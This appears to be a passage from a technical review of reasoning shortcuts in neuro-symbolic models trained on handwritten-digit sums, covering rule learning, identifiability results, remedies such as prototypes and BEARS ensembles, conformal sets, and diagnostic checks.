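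For example, suppose the current program gives the answer 3 correctly for the pair (1, 2) but wrongly for (0, 4) and (2, 3), and the model gets 95% of examples labelled 3 wrong. NSIL divides the 95 points equally among the three pairs, so the next program receives a penalty of about 32 for each pair that still gives 3. But when the label is 3, the network reads only (1, 2), with an average confidence of 75%. NSIL therefore removes the penalty for (1, 2) and adds one of 75 if the next program does not give 3 for that pair. It then searches for the program with the lowest total of penalties and length.

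Both systems trained on 3,000 series of two to five images, labelled with their sum or product.

| System | Digits right, sums | Average error, sums of 100 images | Digits right, products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.8% | 450 | 9.8% |
| LSTM with NAC | 7.0% | 435 | 0.0% |
| MetaAbd | 95.3% | 6.6 | 97.7% |
| MetaAbd, one labelled image per digit | 98.1% | 4.7 | 97.9% |
| NSIL | 98.4% | 4.0 | 98.3% |

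The NAC failed here, although it scored 97.6% in the original experiment. Dai and Muggleton attribute the failure to the large amount of data such networks need. MetaAbd sometimes got stuck in a local optimum, especially on sums, where many more readings fit each answer than for products. Ten labelled images helped a lot, although a network trained on them alone read only 20% to 35% of digits correctly. Cunnington and colleagues attribute NSIL's advantage to its use of all the readings that fit an answer, whereas MetaAbd uses only one. The same difference appeared on long sums with the rule supplied.

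The answers alone largely reveal the rule in these tasks because the vocabulary of operations is so small. No product of single digits equals 11 or 13, so a few such labels exclude multiplication before the network has read any images. Five digits can't add up to more than 45, so a larger label excludes addition, but their product can be as high as 59,049.

A harder task for NSIL had two versions, whose rules gave the same range of answers. In one, the label was the sum of two digits. In the other, it was the second digit if the first was even, and the second digit plus 9 if the first was odd. NSIL learned the correct rule in both. The table gives its digit accuracy.

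| Training pairs | 24,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 98.9% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Even or odd rule | 98.6% | 97.4% | 96.2% |

The even or odd rule looks more complicated but gives more information about the digits. Every label except 9 allows only one second digit, so once the learner knows the rule, 90% of the examples in effect include a digit label.

With 24,000 pairs, NSIL got as many sums right as NeurASP, which was given the correct rule. With 1,200 pairs, NSIL got 87.8% right and NeurASP got 91.5%, so having to find the rule was a disadvantage only when data was scarce. A larger vocabulary mostly makes the search slower. On the even or odd task, adding subtraction, multiplication, division and eight further "plus" relations increased the search time from 8 minutes to 16 hours, though NSIL still found the rule.

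NSIL also learned from yes/no labels. Each example showed several small sets of the digits 1 to 5, and the label was yes if some choice of at most two digits included a member of every set. For {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the answer is yes, because 1 and 4 are enough. For {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, it is no, because three digits are needed. Swapping the names of the digits never changes the answer, yet NSIL read 99.3% of the images correctly. The images in each set were always in ascending order, which probably provided the missing information, since only the true names keep every set in order.

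### When unknown rules still allow the digits to be learned

Wang and colleagues proved a condition under which a low error on answers guarantees a low error on digits, even when the learner knows only a family of possible rules. For any two digits, such as 2 and 7, every rule in the family must give at least two different answers across the pairs (2, 2), (2, 7), (7, 2) and (7, 7). If a network then reads some 2s as 7s and others correctly, every rule in the family will produce some wrong answers. Weighted sums meet this condition, because changing a digit with a nonzero weight always changes the answer.

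The proof also assumes that the network reads at least some fixed share of every digit's images correctly. Weighted sums show why an assumption like this is needed. Suppose the training images show only the digits 0 to 4 and the true weights are 2 and 4. If the network read every digit as twice its value and the learner chose the weights 1 and 2, every answer would still be right. This can't happen when the training images include all ten digits in every combination, because twice 9 is not a digit.

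In the experiments with unknown weights described earlier, the best systems reached 96% to 98% digit accuracy from 4,000 pairs. The same network reached 93% with 4,000 digit labels and 96% with 8,000, which is the fairer comparison because 4,000 pairs contain 8,000 images. With four digits per sum, the best result was 51%, or 78% after pre-training on 16 labelled images, far below the accuracy with known weights.

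### Wrong digits and a wrong rule that cancel out

When a model learns both to read the digits and to combine them, a wrong rule can compensate for misread digits. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (NeurIPS 2025). They accept a model that renames the digits if its names correspond one-to-one to the true digits and its rule still gives the right answer for every combination, including those missing from the training data.

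In the main example, the label shows whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). The training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second value from the first.

| First digit | Second digit | Correct label | Model's answer | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes |
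| Odd | Odd | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Odd | Even | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Even | Odd | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | No |

The model uses only two names for the ten digits and subtracts instead of adding. It still gets every training label right, but it gets every pair of the kind missing from training wrong. If the correct parity rule had been built in, the same two names would have given the right answer for those pairs too.

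Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck network, which passes its digit readings to a learned rule layer, on these data. The F1 score for its answers was 0.99 on new images of the kinds of pair it had seen in training and 0.01 on the kind missing from training. Guessing would have scored far higher on the missing kind, so the model had consistently learned a rule like subtraction.

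Their theorem gives conditions under which this can't happen. Two are the same as with a known rule: each image shows a definite digit, and the digits determine the answer. The third is that when two combinations of digits lead to different answers, the rule layer must not answer more confidently for a mixture of them than for whichever combination gives the more confident answer. If no deterministic joint shortcut exists for the training data, every model that meets these conditions and fits the data perfectly has the right digits and the right rule, apart from renaming.

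Sums of all hundred pairs pass this test when the model reads each image separately, because no two digits can share a name. Parity fails badly, because even with all hundred pairs the labels require only that no even digit share a name with an odd one. About 834 million ways of reading the ten digits meet this requirement, and only 3.6 million of those keep all ten apart. Supplying the parity rule reduces the number of readings that fit to 19.5 million.

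The experiments matched the theory closely. The table gives F1 scores after the best renaming, averaged over five runs with all hundred pairs in training. The rule score measures how well the learned rule works on true digits.

| Model | Sum, digits | Sum, rule | Parity, digits | Parity, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.99 | – | 0.43 | – |
| DeepProbLog variant, rule learned | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
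| Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

All five had an answer F1 of at least 0.90 on both tasks, but none learned the digits from parity. A digit F1 of 0.07 is what a model gets if it uses one label for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Such a model uses only four of the hundred entries in its rule table, and training never corrects the other 96, which explains why the rule scores are close to chance.

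Networks that fit the sums didn't always learn the right digits either. The concept bottleneck network's loss normally included a term that encouraged it to use all ten names. Without this term, it still got 98% of sums right, but its digit accuracy fell to 80% and its rule was correct for only 42% of digit pairs. Since no deterministic shortcut fits these data, the network probably represented some digits as mixtures of names, which the theorem's third condition is meant to prevent.

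Most of the remedies that Bortolotti and colleagues tried on parity had little effect. They trained the network to reconstruct its input images, to use all names equally often, and to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning). None of these, even in combination, made the network better at recognising the digits or learning the rule. Contrastive learning made the network use more names, but they didn't match the true digits any better.

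When training left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, labelling every digit raised the answer F1 on those pairs from 0.01 to only 0.40, because no training example gave the rule layer the answer for such a pair. Training the rule layer directly on true digits and their answers, alone, left the score at 0.01. Combining the two raised it to 0.97.

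## Ways to prevent or expose wrong digit readings

The formula for counting relabellings also points to four kinds of remedy. A designer can change the rule, add information about the training data, change the loss so that correct answers alone are not enough to minimise it, or limit the relabellings that the network can represent. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues worked out how each kind of change affects the count, and tested several of these changes.

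Most of the tests used MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with eight equations and 36 relabellings that fit.

### A second rule for the same digits

Little about the rule can be changed without it ceasing to be addition, but each pair of images can be given a second label, such as the product. The sum and product together determine the two digits except for their order. For example, only 4 and 6 have the sum 10 and the product 24. In MNIST-EvenOdd, 6 appears with both 0 and 4. The network must read the first pair as 0 and 6 and the second as 4 and 6, in some order, so it must read 6 correctly because 6 is the only digit in both pairs. This fixes the other even digits one after another, and the same argument works for the odd digits. The number of possible readings that fit all the labels therefore falls from 36 to 1, the correct one.

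Some second labels help less. The survey by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of two equations, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger still leaves shortcuts, such as reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Adding the product instead leaves four possible readings, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues wrongly say that it leaves only the true digits. Using the sum, the product and the comparison together would leave only the correct reading.

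The 2023 experiment used three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The table gives F1 scores for the digits, in per cent.

| Answer labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

Products alone give no information about 2s, because a 2 appears only with a 0. This remedy requires a second set of answers, which may not exist outside arithmetic.

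Another option is to add knowledge about which digits are likely to occur together, such as the preference for sorted digits in Song and Hoehndorf's method. Their method multiplies the weight of any reading that breaks a preference by a factor below 1, whereas a strict rule would exclude it. This is safer because a mistaken strict rule can exclude the true digits. But a soft preference doesn't remove any shortcuts. The loss compares the total weight of the readings that give the right answer with the total weight of all readings. Once the network is certain of a reading with the right sum, the two totals are equal and the loss is zero, even if the reading breaks a preference. The preference can therefore steer training only while the network is still uncertain.

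### Labels for a few digits

On MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for one even digit and one odd digit are in principle enough to rule out wrong readings. If the network reads 4s correctly, the equations determine the other even digits. Reading any one odd digit correctly likewise determines the other odd digits.

In practice, adding labels for every 4 and every 9 left the digit F1 about the same, at 0.1% for DeepProbLog and 0.2% for logic tensor networks. A network that had learned only those two digits would have scored about 20%, so these networks had not learned even the labelled digits.

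The weight of the digit labels in the loss may explain this. Suppose the network has settled on reading 4s as 7s and 6s as 3s. When a 4 appears with a 6, the sum favours reading the 4 as a 7, and the digit label favours reading it as a 4. If the sums have weight 1 in the loss and the digit labels have weight w, the loss is lowest when

p(4) = w / (1 + w)

With w below 1, the network therefore still reads the 4 as a 7, though with less confidence. The true digits would give a lower loss, but the network would have to change its readings of several digits at once to reach it. The wrong reading is now a local minimum and no longer a shortcut in the formal sense.

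Labelling can also take a lot of work. If a network processes both images together, labels for some combinations of digits may not carry over to the others, so in the worst case someone has to label every combination. Labels for more complex images may be unreliable. In a driving task with 21 yes/no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts from 39% to 61%, but its F1 for driving actions fell from 71% to 68%. The labels for concepts related to turning left were especially poor.

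### Reconstruction, entropy, smoothing and contrastive learning

A reconstruction loss requires a second network to redraw each image from the classifier's predicted digit. If the classifier assigns 3s and 5s the same label, the second network gets the same input for both and can't redraw both correctly. Perfect reconstruction therefore rules out every labelling that merges digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, this leaves two labellings, the true one and the shortcut that exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on. On MNIST-Half, the task with four equations and the digits 0 to 4, it leaves only the true labelling, because both shortcuts merge two digits.

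An entropy term, which rewards using all digit names about equally often, also discourages merging and takes little compute. But it doesn't guarantee correct readings, because the network can satisfy it by spreading the names over the wrong groups of images.

The table shows the number of relabellings that should remain on MNIST-EvenOdd and the digit F1 scores from 2023, in per cent. The counts assume that each term fully achieves its purpose and that the model adds the digits it reads.

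| Remedy | Relabellings left | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Entropy and labels | 1 | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 1 | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) repeated these tests with similar results and also measured how many digit names each network used. With reconstruction alone, all three systems used only three of the ten names, the fewest that the equations allow. They were still merging digits, which reconstruction should have prevented. This is probably because the drawing network also received numbers meant to describe the handwriting style. If these numbers also describe the shape of the digit, the network can redraw the image without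 a correct digit name. The theory assumes that they don't, but nothing in the loss seems to enforce this.

Combining labels with the entropy term worked much better for two of the systems. Labels for 4 and 9 prevent the network from swapping even and odd digits, and the entropy term makes it harder for the network to stay in a solution that uses only a few digit names. The semantic loss model probably improved less because its separate answer layer can produce the right sum from wrong digits.

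The survey's overview of remedies lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on tasks of this type. The scores above don't support that for MNIST-EvenOdd.

Smoothing limits how certain the network can be about a digit. This excludes shortcuts in which the network is fully certain of a wrong digit, but an even mixture of two wrong readings can still give the right answer if the network predicts both digits jointly. If it reads each image separately, smoothing conflicts with learning sums, because a limit of 90% confidence per digit, for example, caps the probability of the intended pair at 81%.

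Contrastive learning also works against merging, by rewarding similar outputs for altered copies of an image and different outputs for different images. It is easier to train than reconstruction, but it also has no formal guarantee. The alterations must not change the digit; turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9. The survey lists no test of contrastive learning on restricted sums with a known rule.

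### Separate reading and prototypes

Reading each image separately takes almost no extra effort with digits, and on complete sums it removed every shortcut. The 2023 paper also tested the parity of three bits. Every run learned a shortcut when the network processed all three images together, and none did when it processed them separately. A shared classifier can't swap 0 and 1 here, because flipping all three bits always changes their parity, whereas flipping both bits in XOR never does. Separate reading still leaves 36 solutions on MNIST-EvenOdd, so it has to be combined with another method there. It is also harder to apply to photographs, because another program first has to find the objects, and that program makes mistakes too.

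Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave the prototype method, which also worked on small Sudoku boards, one labelled image of each digit. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers first on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies, then on sums. The table gives digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd, in per cent. CCN+ builds constraints into the network's output.

| System | Sums only | Pretrained on the labelled images | Prototypes |
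|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| Semantic loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| Logic tensor networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| CCN+ | 3 | 33 | 96 |

Prototypes probably work better because the network computes them and they change as it learns. In an ordinary classifier, training on sums can change which digit the network assigns to all 4s, while the few labelled 4s have little influence. In a prototype network, anything that moves the points that represent 4s also moves the labelled 4, because it looks like the others. To read 4s as 7s, the network would have to separate the labelled 4 from all the similar images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that if images of the same digit form clear clusters, one labelled image per digit rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image would.

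They also varied the amount of data without digit labels. Ordinary classifiers became unstable and depended heavily on their random initialisation, whereas the prototype networks gave stable readings as the data increased.

If a digit has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at a random point near the average of the others. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example and to 42% when two had none. Photographs are also much less likely to form clear clusters, and on the driving task 126 labelled images raised concept F1 only from 8% to 16%.

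### Pretraining and pretrained digit readers

Pretraining on a few labels only changes where training starts. Just as many relabellings still fit the sums, so training on them can still move the network to a shortcut. The scores in the middle column of the table varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 11 to 25 points. Pretraining is more useful when the answers determine the digits but training gets stuck in a local minimum, as in the sums with unknown weights.

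A large pretrained model could also supply the readings directly. If its digit names stay fixed, training on sums can't change them, so shortcuts of this type can't arise. The August 2026 revision of the survey gives several reasons to expect good concepts from such models. They are trained on a very wide range of images, and people can describe a concept to them in words. Training a model to match huge numbers of images to captions also works somewhat like training it with concept labels on many tasks at once, since it can hardly match them without telling basic colours and shapes apart.

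But the survey also cites 2025 studies in which vision-language models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. In such cases, using their outputs as labels would add errors to training. These studies tested older models and didn't involve MNIST. Digits are an easy case, because a large pretrained model has almost certainly seen many images of digits along with their names. Its pretraining would then supply the information that these experiments withhold.

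Language models can have a related problem when they also write the rules. The survey describes 2025 work by Stein and colleagues in which models named the concepts in a task and wrote a program that used them. Some concepts did not correspond properly to anything in the input, yet the answers were highly accurate. The survey compares this to reasoning shortcuts but notes a different cause, since there is no fixed rule whose ambiguity could explain it. It is still unknown whether language models also learn shortcuts in the strict sense, and existing theory doesn't cover models without separate concepts and rules.

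An older use of the term refers to questions that require two facts, such as "In which city of the Orange Free State was the writer of *The Lord of the Rings* born?" A model should identify Tolkien and then look up his birthplace, but it could also answer "Bloemfontein" just because the question mentions the Orange Free State. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal found that models trained on such questions often matched keywords in this way. These models may have the right concepts but have learned the wrong rule, so the closest parallel is the model that learned to subtract instead of finding the parity.

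### Why separate readings leave no room for doubt

If two readings fit the data equally well, a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of one half. Most of the models described so far predict each digit independently, so they can't do this without getting answers wrong.

Take XOR with an image of a 1 and an image of a 0, so the label is 1. Both the correct reading (1, 0) and the swapped reading (0, 1) fit. A network that reads each image separately can express doubt only by giving each image a probability of one half for each digit. It then also gives a probability of one quarter each to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong answer. If p is the probability that it names each image correctly,

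P(label 1) = p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.82 at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, and 1 only at p = 1 or p = 0. The loss therefore falls as the network becomes more certain of either naming, and the random start determines which one it learns, as Song and Hoehndorf point out. The survey cites a 2025 proof that, for most rules, a network with independent predictions can't represent the right amount of uncertainty.

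MNIST-Half gives a similar result with three solutions. The network could read a 2 and a 3 as (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1), which all add up to 5. If it could give each pair a probability of one third, it would always get the sum right. But if it reads the two digits independently with the same uncertainty, the probability of a 5 is only one third.

### Ensembles with different shortcuts

BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by averaging the predictions of several networks. Each network can be certain of its own reading and still get the sums right. If the networks have learned different shortcuts, their average is uncertain only about the digits they read differently.

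Networks with different random starts may still learn the same shortcut, so BEARS trains them one after another and encourages each new one to differ. For the network with number t, training maximises

log P(s) + γ₁ × KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁ to p_t) + γ₂ × H(p_t)

The first term is the usual one for correct sums. KL measures how far the new network's digit probabilities are from the average of all the networks so far, and H is the entropy, which is higher when a network is less certain. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

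The table shows the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence and its accuracy on MNIST-Half (the expected calibration error, in percentage points), for digit pairs from the training equations and for new pairs.

| Model | Digits, training pairs | Digits, new pairs | Answers, training pairs | Answers, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69 | 87 | 2 | 92 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64 | 77 | 1 | 83 |
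| BEARS | 37 | 38 | 9 | 39 |

The single network is well calibrated on the sums it trained on, so its confidence in those answers does not indicate that the digits are wrong. BEARS roughly halves the gap between confidence and accuracy on digits, but the remaining gap of 37 points is still large. An equal mixture of the three solutions would have almost no gap, because it would give each possible reading of a 2 a probability of one third and be right one third of the time. The other two systems improved by similar amounts with BEARS, although with semantic loss the gap on new answers was still 75 points.

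BEARS kept high confidence only for 0s. Marconato and colleagues describe this as correct, but the equations 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 also determine the 1s. The uncertainty about 1s is therefore unnecessary and may explain part of the larger gap on familiar answers.

Training takes longer with each added network, although five to ten were enough in these experiments. BEARS can show which labels are worth collecting, though it doesn't correct any digits by itself. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers started with ten labelled red squares and then asked for labels where the model was least certain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 labels. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when they chose examples to label at random or by a single network's uncertainty.

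### Diffusion models and averaging over symmetries

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, from 2025, represent the same kind of uncertainty with a single network. The network starts with every digit hidden and reveals them in several steps. Within a step it predicts digits independently, so existing methods for computing the answer still work, but each step takes into account the digits already revealed. In the XOR example, it could first label the left image 0 or 1 with equal probability, then give the right image the other digit. Both correct combinations would then have a probability of one half, and the wrong ones would have a probability of zero.

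This works only if the network reveals the two digits in separate steps. The loss has one part for recovering hidden digits, one for recovering hidden answers, and one that favours high entropy. According to the survey, the method matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in digit accuracy on new combinations, and it doesn't require choosing the size of an ensemble.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's averaging method takes even less computation, since it adjusts the output of an already trained network. But it uses only reversible renamings. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half merge digits, so the method can't represent them, and it could account for only one of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd. An ensemble or a diffusion model suits these tasks better.

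### Sets of possible digits

A model can also use conformal prediction to report a set of possible digits that includes the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time. The method first scores n calibration images whose digits are known. Each image's score is −log of the probability that the network gave to the true digit, so a lower probability gives a higher score. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉-th lowest score. For a new image, the set includes every digit whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but the sets will be large.

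In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) build a set of possible digit pairs and a set of possible sums, then use the rule to shrink both. They remove any digit pair whose sum is not in the second set, and any sum that none of the remaining pairs produces. One round is enough to make the sets consistent. If each original set has 90% coverage and the rule is correct, both smaller sets are guaranteed at least 80% coverage, and in practice they usually have more.

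The table shows the results on MNIST-EvenOdd with DeepProbLog, trained without digit labels. The earlier method shrinks only the answer set.

| Method | Digit pairs in the set | True pair included | Sums in the set | True sum included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 1 | 13% | 1 | 72% |
| Earlier method | 100 | 100% | 1.55 | 90% |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | 12.1 | 90% | 1.55 | 90% |

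The earlier method returned all hundred digit pairs because any stricter threshold would have left out the true digits too often. The network had learned wrong digits with high confidence, so its probabilities for the true digits were often close to zero.

The reduction to 12 pairs comes almost entirely from the predicted sums. If the eight equations are equally common, an average of eight ordered digit pairs share each sum, so 1.55 sums correspond to about 12.4 pairs. The new set does accurately represent what the network has learned, but it is little more than a list of all pairs with the predicted sums, and the network's digit readings add almost no information. This also explains why coverage is the same for digits and sums.

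Users can also limit the size of the sets and get an estimate of how often they will contain the correct answer. When the sets for chest X-rays were limited to two diagnoses and five combinations of symptoms, they contained the correct diagnosis 91% of the time and the correct symptoms 89%.

The main drawback is that the method needs calibration data with digit labels, for which the researchers used a fifth of the test set. Anyone with that many labels could also train on some of them, and ten labelled images, used with prototypes, were enough to correct most of the readings. The guarantee assumes that new examples resemble the calibration examples, so it may fail when new digit pairs appear.

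### Telling a shortcut from a training failure

When digit accuracy is low, comparing it with a few other measurements usually shows what went wrong. If some images have digit labels, the first things to compare are answer accuracy, digit accuracy and matched accuracy.

| Training answers | New answers, same digit pairs | Digit accuracy | Matched accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Correct reading |
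| High | High | Low | High | Shortcut that swaps names |
| High | High | Low | Low | Shortcut that merges digits |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Memorised training images |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Failure to fit the data |

If matched accuracy is high, a few labelled images are enough to rename the classes without retraining. Renaming doesn't work for merged digits. For example, in the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcuts that use only three names, the best renaming gets three of the ten digits right.

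A confusion matrix, with a row for each true digit and a column for each reported digit, shows this in more detail. If the network has learned a shortcut, nearly all the images in a row fall in one column, often the wrong one. If a row is spread over several columns, the network reads images of the same digit differently, perhaps because of untidy handwriting or memorisation.

A more decisive check is to take the most common reading in each row of the matrix as a relabelling and apply it to all the digit pairs in the training data. If every answer is right, the network has found a shortcut, and longer training on the same data won't help. If some answers are wrong, the data rule out this relabelling and the problem lies in training. In the MNIST-Half experiment with the added equation 0 + 2 = 2, the relabellings from the systems stuck at 41% would have given some wrong answers.

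A test with a different rule can expose a shortcut without digit labels, but only if the shortcut gives wrong answers under that rule. For example, the parity of the sum would not reveal the shift by 5 that fits sums modulo 10, because shifting both digits changes the sum by 0 or 10. Products would reveal it, because two 1s read as 6s would give 36 instead of 1. The test requires correct answers under the new rule, but only for a few examples.

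Training several networks from different random starts can expose wrong digit readings without additional labels. If only one reading of the digits is consistent with the data, all networks that fit the answers perfectly must read the digits the same way. When such networks disagree about many clear images, at least one has learned a shortcut. If the networks' answer accuracy also varies a lot, some of them have probably just failed to train.

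Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. With sums modulo 10, where the true digits and the shortcut are about equally likely, five successful networks would all agree by chance one time in 16. The risk is greater on restricted sums because training can favour one shortcut. With logic tensor networks on MNIST-Half, an ordinary ensemble had a calibration gap of 69 points, compared with 70 for a single network, so its members had probably learned nearly the same wrong digits. BEARS, which trains the networks to disagree, reduced the gap to 36 points. Networks trained this way are therefore a better test than networks that differ only in their random start.
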